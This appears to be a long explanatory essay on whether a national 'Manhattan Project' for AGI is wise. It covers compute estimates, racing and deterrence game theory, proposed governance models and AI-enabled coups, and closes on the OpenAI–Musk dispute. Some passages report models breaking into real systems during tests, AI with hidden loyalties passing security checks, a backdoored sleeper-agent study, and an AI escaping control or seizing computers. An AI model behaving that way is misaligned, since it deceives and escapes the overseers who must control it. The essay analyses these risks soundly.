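One calculation starts from a budget. NASA took about 0.8% of GDP at the height of the Apollo programme, which was equivalent to $244 billion a year in 2025. Suppose the government spends this for three years, with 80% going on hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. If the chips then train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the number of operations is:

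0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

Here 2.2 × 10¹⁰ is the operations per second that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, 0.4 accounts for the chips running below full speed, and the final 2 is the speedup from using less precise arithmetic.

The other calculation projects Nvidia's sales and assumes that the project takes over most of the AI chips in the country. The result is the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's headline estimate, which lies between the two results, is that a national project could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

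Epoch AI estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the US government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. The estimate may be too low, because the calculation seems to assume that a chip running at 40% of its top speed uses only 40% of its full power, when it would probably use considerably more.

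The four companies' capital spending in 2026 is about three times the $244 billion that Epoch AI assumed in its budget calculation a year earlier, though much of it goes on other things. A national project's main advantage would therefore come from combining American chips, which Epoch AI estimated would give it four to five times the computing power of the largest separate project. But those chips already have customers. A government that took them would interrupt the services that pay for the boom, and might set off the crash that Tooze's colleague had in mind.

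The estimate also assumes strong political support and a steady supply of chips. A war over Taiwan could create that support but cut off the chips. Very large training runs also need preliminary experiments that more money can't always shorten, which may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. No national project has started, so finishing such a run by the end of 2027 is no longer realistic. The estimate covers only the size of the training run, not whether a model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be AGI.

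### What the comparison does to policy

Comparing AI with the wartime Manhattan Project makes speed seem like a duty and limits on AI companies seem unpatriotic. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large AI companies, argues that they use the comparison to win government support. It also warns that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

Urgency can be justified, because a slow and careful debate could be disastrous if an enemy were close to a decisive weapon. But the wartime scientists were mistaken about how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, and a government that adopts their urgency should check the intelligence behind it. Today that would mean finding out how hard China is really trying to build AGI.

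The comparison also encourages people to think of AI development as having a finish line. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the AI Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with one end point and one winner. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge suggests that people may be confusing companies with countries. The leading firms compete for market share, but a country can benefit from AI that someone else invented. For countries other than the United States and China, the image of an arms race is harmful as well as misleading, because it makes their AI policy seem like a choice between two sides.

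Defenders of the race reply that self-improving AI could make a short lead permanent. This is possible, but the history of the atomic bomb is not evidence for it. The United States reached a clear goal in 1945, a working bomb, but its monopoly lasted four years. A government that believes the race has a finish line may use its whole lead to get there first and have no plan for what follows.

The comparison is also weak on accidents. Gibbons lists safety among the parts of it that analysts have neglected. Two Los Alamos physicists died after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946, but the greatest danger from atomic bombs was that someone would decide to use one. Unlike a bomb, an AI model can act by itself, and in 2026 several models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. A policy aimed mainly at keeping AI from enemies would not have prevented these incidents,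 because the models were in their owners' hands.

Some Manhattan Project physicists worried about an accident on a global scale, in which the heat of an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere alight. They calculated that it could not, because the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it. AI developers can test a model and limit what it can access, but they have no theory for making an equally firm calculation.

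Tooze objects to historical comparisons for almost the opposite reason. He thinks they comfort people, because everyone knows how the story ended. The West won the Cold War and nobody fought a nuclear war, so calling AI a new Manhattan Project suggests that this race will turn out well too. Talk of the project also tends to leave out Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The comparison can therefore both hurry people and reassure them, which is dangerous if the main risk is an accident.

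Martin and Halina would rather compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Its effects were enormous but spread across the whole economy. The grid comparison fits the way most people use AI better than the bomb does, and it directs attention to standards, access and reliability. It fits the frontier labs less well, because an AI model can be copied onto a disk and can help design its successor, unlike a power station.

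## Would one national project be safer than several rival labs?

A single national project would end the race between American labs, which could give researchers more time to make AI safe. But it might intensify the race with China, and it would give one group control of the country's most powerful technology. Several researchers have weighed these effects since 2024. Few of them recommend a single project, and some say they can't tell whether it would help or harm.

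### The case for one project

In a close race, a lab that pauses for safety risks losing its lead. If the American labs merged, no domestic rival could overtake the project while it paused.

Every separate attempt to build superintelligence is also another gamble. Suppose that each of five labs has a 5% chance of building a system that escapes its control and causes a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, the total risk is

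1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

compared with 5% for a single project that is as careful as each lab. This probably exaggerates the benefit. Labs that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring the total for five labs closer to 5%. A merged project might also be less careful than the best lab, whose safety research the others could have copied.

A single project should be easier to guard because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could rely on the intelligence agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, labs may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their weights.

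Officials could also halt one project with a single decision. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a national project would be unacceptably dangerous, but accepts that slowing down might be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate.

Supporters also argue that a national project would be more democratic, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought no CEO should command such a technology. Secrecy would weaken this argument, since voters can't judge decisions they never hear about. A government can also control AI without owning it, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed.

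### Racing, power and security

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the paper a rough note and is not very confident in its conclusions.

Merging the Western projects would end the race between them, but this might improve safety less than expected. Teams inside a large project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate labs without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because labs look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible and try to sell products that customers trust.

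A single American project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead, which would make it easier for the US to stop at the most dangerous point. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could reduce that gain. China might also merge its own labs in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. And a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

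Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western lab would have both the skill and the motive to expose the project's misconduct. The project would face less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also probably work more closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal warns that government overreach in dealing with the labs could slow innovation and make other countries trust American technology less.

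Careful design could limit the damage by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by legally restricting its lobbying or media investments. But private labs sell their models because they need to compete, whereas the project would do so only while its rules required it. Forethought had seen no plan that explained what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring those rules.

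A single national project would have more money to spend on security but would also be a more tempting target. If it grew much larger than the separate labs combined, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit. Forethought thinks that the project's model weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them. Centralising might therefore protect the weights better against terrorists than against China.

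Forethought tentatively prefers several projects to one. It fears that concentrated power could lead to a permanent dictatorship, and doubts that centralising would do much to prevent an AI takeover. This preference depends partly on its researchers' view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% might reasonably accept more political risk for a better chance of pausing AI development.

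The researchers list several ways they could be wrong. The government might be able to protect one project but not several, China might have too few chips to respond, or someone might design checks that a powerful project could not escape. Regulation might fail to restrain separate labs. This last worry looks stronger than it did in 2024, because the American state laws passed since then make labs disclose risks but do not limit how fast they develop new models.

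Some people favour a national project because they expect one anyway and want to design it well. Forethought doubts that one is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. The government could also stop the leading lab from pulling too far ahead, for example by making it sell competitors the weights of somewhat weaker models.

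### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

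On these assumptions, an American project would threaten China's survival. China would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because if Chinese spies could steal the results, the United States would lose its lead, and if they could not, China would have more reason to attack.

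Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, all unsatisfactory:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress, but its electricity use, supply chains and hiring would probably give it away.
- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

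An attack would still be far from certain, because China would have to fear retaliation and might not know when the project was about to succeed. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme during its four-year nuclear monopoly.

Winning would bring other dangers. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive lead probably requires a sudden leap in ability, which leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge would gain an overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions.

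Levin and Maas, like many others, describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think these dangers make it a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table gives their illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

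The version above follows the paper's text. The paper's table swaps the two sides' results when only one races, which would make restraint the best choice even against a rival that raced.

Let *p* be the American estimate of the chance that China will hold back. Restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better if *p* is above 1/9, so the United States would need to be only about 11% confident that China will hold back.

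This result depends heavily on the low value assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be 50% confident. If it were worth 12, racing would be better at any level of confidence, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who expect to control superintelligence easily and don't expect a war can therefore accept this reasoning and still want to race.

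RAND has described the race to AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma. But in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

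### If a rival races anyway

American restraint might achieve little if China went ahead regardless, and Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it would consider as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China kept control. Building it carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back a 20% risk, so a government that cares only about survival would build it.

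The example counts only the risk of losing control. Suppose that going ahead also brings an independent 15% chance of an equally disastrous war or seizure of power. The total risk of building superintelligence is then

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%

and holding back is slightly safer. In the original example, an agreement with good inspections could also change the answer by bringing the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. The case for racing therefore needs evidence of what China is likely to do, and the mere possibility of a Chinese project is not enough.

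In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This fits the public record of China's AI policy. If China has no secret programme, an American Manhattan Project for AI could easily provoke one.

Inspectors might struggle to tell whether either side was cheating. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which inspections have worked before. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because the most capable models so far have come from commercial labs, and the restricted Claude Mythos is the same model as the public Fable. Inspectors could count chips, but they would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

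*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that racing for strategic advantage becomes more viable if AGI is close and an agreement looks unlikely, and that cooperative development works best when there is more time and alignment is easier.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would sabotage a country's bid for dominance in AI. Other states would have reason to interfere because they would be in danger if the country lost control of its AI and at its mercy if it kept control. They could use anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope that the threat alone will deter states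 from seeking dominance.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes the sabotage as preventive. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that has already begun. Under MAIM, a state would have to act on a guess about what a rival's project might become. No agreed sign distinguishes a bid for dominance from an ordinary large training run, and a government that waits for certainty may wait too long.

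Barnett and Scher doubt that such a balance would be stable. Labs would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that rival states could no longer watch or sabotage them. If better methods greatly reduced the number of chips needed for frontier training, states might be unable to detect a rival's project or be sure of stopping it.

Other critics reject the threats themselves. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for a rival's AI-enabled military power instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

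The history of the atomic bomb offers some support for both sides. The Allies sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water, but the Soviet Union spied on the American project and copied the bomb. A rival that can steal a project's results may choose to do so instead of destroying them.

### How a national project could fail

Barnett and Scher list seven ways for an American project to fail, roughly in the order in which they might happen:

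1. China overtakes it.
2. Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous AI.
3. Its progress provokes sabotage or war.
4. It runs short of computing power, or its methods stop improving.
5. It builds an AI that it can't control.
6. Its AI gives no decisive advantage, perhaps because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or fear of such abuse stops the government from using it at all.

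The project would have to avoid all seven risks to achieve its aims. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, and the risks were independent, it would have about a 48% chance of avoiding them all (0.9⁷). But the risks are connected. For example, a project that hurried to stay ahead of China would have less time to make its AI controllable.

Barnett and Scher also rate the risks of four possible futures. "Lock-in" here means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a global dictatorship.

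| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high for both a national project and private labs. They think a national project would reduce misuse but make war and lock-in more likely. These ratings are their judgements, and both work at MIRI, which favours an international halt. Readers who think a halt is unlikely may still want to compare the other two options.

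### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on centralising but proposes ways to make it less dangerous. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying abilities. For emergencies, the project could copy CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

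Both technical staff and leaders could pause the work in an emergency. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or reject the training of new models. Separate teams would audit the project, estimate the risk of catastrophe, follow foreign progress and develop ways to verify a treaty. The project would also limit what its AI systems could do when helping with research.

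Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders to remain willing to abandon the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. This may be the hardest safeguard to maintain, because the government would have created the project to win. The board would also need a president who respected its decisions, so the proposal does not fully answer Forethought's question about what would make a powerful project obey its rules.

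### Alternatives to a Manhattan Project

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose modelling a national effort on the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian. They think a secret military project would make people distrust AI, much as people came to distrust nuclear power because of its association with nuclear weapons. Their programme would pay for education, practical uses such as health care, safety research, new technical approaches and power stations.

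The Genesis Mission already resembles Chessen and Martell's proposal in some ways. But they say little about who would control the most capable models, and a peaceful image might not reassure China, since Apollo was part of a race with the Soviet Union.

Several countries could instead own a project together, as they do with CERN, the European physics laboratory. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) thinks this could be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to other powers. But it would be expensive, slow to set up and hard to secure because its staff would come from many countries.

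Another model is Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Forethought has explored this option, which treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English.

Bostrom prefers to leave AGI to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares. A rival country that owned part of a company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. To make this promise more believable, a company could keep some data centres abroad, or several foreign governments could hold digital keys that let them shut down its computers if enough of them agreed.

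He argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality, he estimates 0.90–0.92 for world share ownership and 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to every American. Both are extremely unequal, and control can be more concentrated than share ownership. One of his examples has founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If these made up 1% of a company's shares and every other share had one vote, their holders would have 91% of the votes.

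AI Futures' *AI 2040* recommends almost the opposite of a Manhattan Project. In its plan, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately accept a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power.

A 2026 RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action" would keep the choice open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises five uncertainties on which RAND thinks the best strategy depends:

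- how soon AI will become too dangerous to be worth developing;
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist;
- whether countries can agree on restraint;
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead;
- whether governments can suppress dangerous AI programmes.

A unilateral American bid may be sensible if the United States can gain and keep a decisive lead. In the meantime, RAND proposes funding safety research, better monitoring of AI, tools for verifying agreements and emergency plans. This is sensible preparation for several futures, but some options may disappear while the government waits, since nobody can recall model weights, for example, once they are published.

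| Model | Ownership | Secrecy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | High | A few senior officials |
| Apollo programme | Publicly funded, with private partners | Mostly open, with protection for valuable models | Civilian agencies |
| CERN | Member countries | Hard to maintain | Member countries |
| Intelsat | Member countries, according to investment | Would depend on the treaty | Weighted votes, with some protection for smaller members |
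| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Commercial secrecy and government security rules | Company boards under the host country's laws |
| *AI 2040* | Dozens of companies | Public research | Companies within an international deal |
| Freedom of Action | Undecided | More government access to information about AI | Undecided |

Changing who owns a project would not by itself stop other countries from starting rival projects. Intelsat was open to international investment, but the Soviet Union and other socialist countries still built a satellite network of their own, Intersputnik.

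## Could the group that controls general AI gain unprecedented power?

Many people in AI fear that whoever controls the first general AI could dominate everyone else. The fear depends on a chain of four claims:

1. One group builds general AI before its rivals.
2. It keeps its lead or extends it.
3. It turns the lead into economic, military or political strength.
4. Nobody can stop it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The first three claims are about how a company or country might gain such a lead. The fourth also matters inside a country, where a president or chief executive might use AI against the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. A government could avoid having to build general AI itself by taking over a lab that had already built it.

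### Getting ahead and staying ahead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 that contain the best-known argument about the first two claims. "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable by improving itself. Yudkowsky thought this could happen to one small team's AI, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought it very unlikely.

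Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help its staff make better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up their own improvement. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need a few key insights and then "thousands of small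 insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to help people build better tools. People still did the thinking, and the software did not improve their brains. An AI that improved its own design would also become a better designer. He compared this to human evolution. Human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains, though about three times as large, yet humans took over the planet. A few insights might make a similar difference to an AI, and a team that found them could be far ahead before anyone copied it.

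Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. He thought farming and industry had produced less extreme winners than the earliest innovations in the history of life, mainly because information had become easier to copy. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Several of these factors now have fairly clear counterparts in AI.

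| Factor | Expected effect on the leader's advantage | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of information | Smaller | Researchers change labs and rivals distil public models |
| Reliance on other firms | Smaller | Most labs depend on the same few chip suppliers |
| Unequal resources | Larger | The American leaders spend far more on computing than most Chinese labs |
| A few crucial design choices | Larger | The transformer was crucial, but many small improvements matter too |
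| Recursivity | Larger | AI does a growing share of the labs' research |

Hanson has so far been closer to the truth about the race than Yudkowsky. Rivals match new public models within months, and no lab has taken over the market. Hanson also expected AI developers to trade innovations, as other companies do, and labs now sell access to their models or give away the weights. The leaders need enormous data centres as well as good ideas, so a small team with an ordinary computer could not compete, though Yudkowsky thought such a team might be enough.

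Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the technology than Hanson, who expected AI to need a great deal of specialised knowledge, gathered piece by piece. Modern models do need much knowledge, but they learn most of it from text through one general training method, and the same model can write software, translate and prove theorems. That makes it easier to imagine a lead in AI turning into a lead in many other fields at once.

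The main disagreement is still unresolved because it is about what will happen when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Leaks could matter less by then, because rivals can't distil a model that a lab uses only internally, and a departing researcher may not understand a method that AI agents developed.

A lead can become more valuable without getting any longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab with a three-month lead is ahead by a factor of

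10^(3/12) ≈ 1.8

If AI researchers fitted ten years of this growth into one year, the same three months would give it a lead of

10^(10 × 3/12) ≈ 316

That is as much growth as the old pace would bring in two and a half years. The second figure is probably too high, because part of the growth comes from new chips, and factories can't easily build those ten times faster. But it shows why a lag of a few months, which looks reassuring today, might not be reassuring in a much faster race.

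### Turning a lead into power

A group with the best AI could make money by selling its services or by competing with its customers. If its AI could do most office work, the group could in effect hire as many skilled workers as its chips could run. But it would still need people to buy its products and courts to protect its property, and a government could tax it, regulate it or break it up.

Military power needs physical equipment too. AI could design a better drone, but a factory would still have to build thousands of them. Hacking is the main exception, since an attacker needs little more than software and computers. But even a very successful hacker might not be able to disable a rival's nuclear submarines, and would be taking a terrible risk by trying.

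The American nuclear monopoly shows that a great technical lead can bring only limited power. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. It had few crews trained to deliver them, and Americans did not want another large war. The Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe throughout the monopoly. Bostrom warned against taking too much comfort from this, because a group with superintelligence might be more confident of winning and have fewer people to persuade.

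AI could also help its owner gain political power by finding an opponent's weaknesses, planning campaigns, writing persuasive messages or watching large numbers of people. These methods need less equipment than a war, and they might go unnoticed until they have worked. It is hard to say how well they would work, since voters and officials could have AI advisers of their own.

Computing hardware limits how much power a group could gain by controlling general AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a January 2018 email from Andrej Karpathy, then in charge of AI at Tesla. He wrote that competitors could copy a published method almost immediately, while better algorithms were "inert without the scale to also make them scary". A group that relies on large data centres also needs electricity, cooling and repairs, which a government can cut off.

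In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might get around this limit by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defending them against other AIs. Several models broke into real systems in 2026, so the first step is less far-fetched than it was. But keeping control of a computer is harder than breaking into it, because the owner can unplug it.

### The people a ruler needs

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. A dictator can't patrol every street, collect every tax or run every power station alone. Soldiers and officials usually obey, but they may refuse an order they think is illegal or likely to fail.

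In August 1991, during a coup by Communist hardliners, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and it lasted about six hours.

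This check often fails, because a ruler may find someone else to carry out the order. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

AI could make soldiers and officials much easier to replace. Drones will fire on a crowd when ordered to unless they are designed to refuse, and an AI official will not leak documents to the press out of conscience. A ruler whose economy runs on AI might also have less to fear from strikes and less need to keep taxpayers content. People would lose some of their influence even if nobody planned a coup.

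### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, the most detailed study of this danger. They argued that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identified three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty:** leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them personally, so they no longer need human supporters.
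- **Secret loyalty:** someone trains an AI to serve them while it appears to serve its official owner. It might pass its security tests, enter military service and act for its real master later.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people have AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design.

A head of state already has legal authority over the armed forces. In the Forethought researchers' scenarios, this leader could insist that military AI put their orders above everyone else's, perhaps in the name of efficiency or national security. Once enough of the army could operate without human consent, the leader could ignore an election result or a court ruling. The leader could also move more slowly, using AI to weaken opponents and remove legal limits one at a time, so that no single step looked like a coup.

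Company insiders have no army, but they make systems that an army may use. A chief executive could give a model a hidden loyalty, and governments might then adopt the model because it was the best available. If the company used that model to train its successors, they could inherit the loyalty. Insiders could also reserve the strongest model for themselves and use it to gain wealth and political influence. Insiders and a president might plot together, since a president has legal authority and a lab has technical skill.

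Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive testing. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had put it there deliberately, and a fixed trigger is much simpler than loyalty to a person. A plotter would need a model that recognised the right moment to act and hid its purpose in many unfamiliar situations.

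The gap between a lab's public and internal models matters politically as well as commercially, because secrecy about internal models would help insiders most directly. Outsiders can't test a model they don't know about or object to how a few executives use it. Even most of the lab's employees may not know which models their leaders have or what instructions those models receive.

A head of state could use official secrecy in a similar way. If the government classified an AI project, most legislators and judges would not know what the executive could now do. They might approve a system for military planning without learning whose orders it would follow in a crisis. Some secrecy is legitimate, because publishing the details of a military model could help an enemy find its weaknesses. This is a reason to have cleared inspectors from outside the executive examine the model, since they can do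 so without making those details public.

Davidson and colleagues have no completed AI-enabled coup to study, so they argue from what future AI might do. Their scenarios also require armed forces or companies to hand a great deal of important work to AI. Armies usually test new equipment for years before adopting it, although a war or fear of falling behind could hurry them.

A group using AI to seize power is also a different danger from an AI takeover, because the group needs an AI that is reliably loyal to it. Developers do not yet fully know how to build one. If alignment proves very hard, the AI may turn against the group as well as everyone else, but if it proves easy, it matters much more whose orders the AI follows. Better alignment research could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while increasing the risk that people use AI to seize power, unless the rules for using AI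 improve too.

### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

Fear that one group would win the AI race shaped the industry from early on. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that AI development probably couldn't be stopped and that someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he proposed that five people (himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technologists) should decide how to use the technology when the right course was unclear.

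Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, which Google owned. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails are good evidence of his fear, but they reveal little about DeepMind's intentions because they give only his view.

By mid-2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that it needed much more computing power than donations could buy. They agreed to consider a for-profit company, then fell out over who would run it. According to notes from a conversation in August, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman insisted that no single person should have absolute control of AGI.

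In September Musk proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He would appoint four members of a full board of 16, which he called a 25% influence and the least he would be comfortable with. Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted the proposal.

On 20 September they told Musk that the plan still gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them it was extremely important to him. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

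In the same email, they also questioned why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while Musk was suing the company, and chose emails that supported its side. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that the message about dictatorship is also in the court records. Neither party disputes the wording, but they disagree about what Musk wanted.

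Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. Altman testified that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)). He also said that Musk wanted his control to pass to his children when he died (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Musk told the court that he had wanted a counterweight to Google and had chosen a non-profit for the public good.

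Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) noted in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that each side accused the other of seeking control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage. The judge had warned the lawyers that the trial was not about the dangers of AI, and she pointed out that Musk was building the same technology.

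On 18 May the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year deadline, and the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its promises or which founder wanted too much control.

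The founders' fear was probably sincere, since they discussed it privately years before the lawsuit. It also helped each of them argue against someone else's control. In practice, it created more competitors. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Musk later started an alternative to OpenAI. This makes it less likely that one company will win easily, but leaves each company less time for safety.

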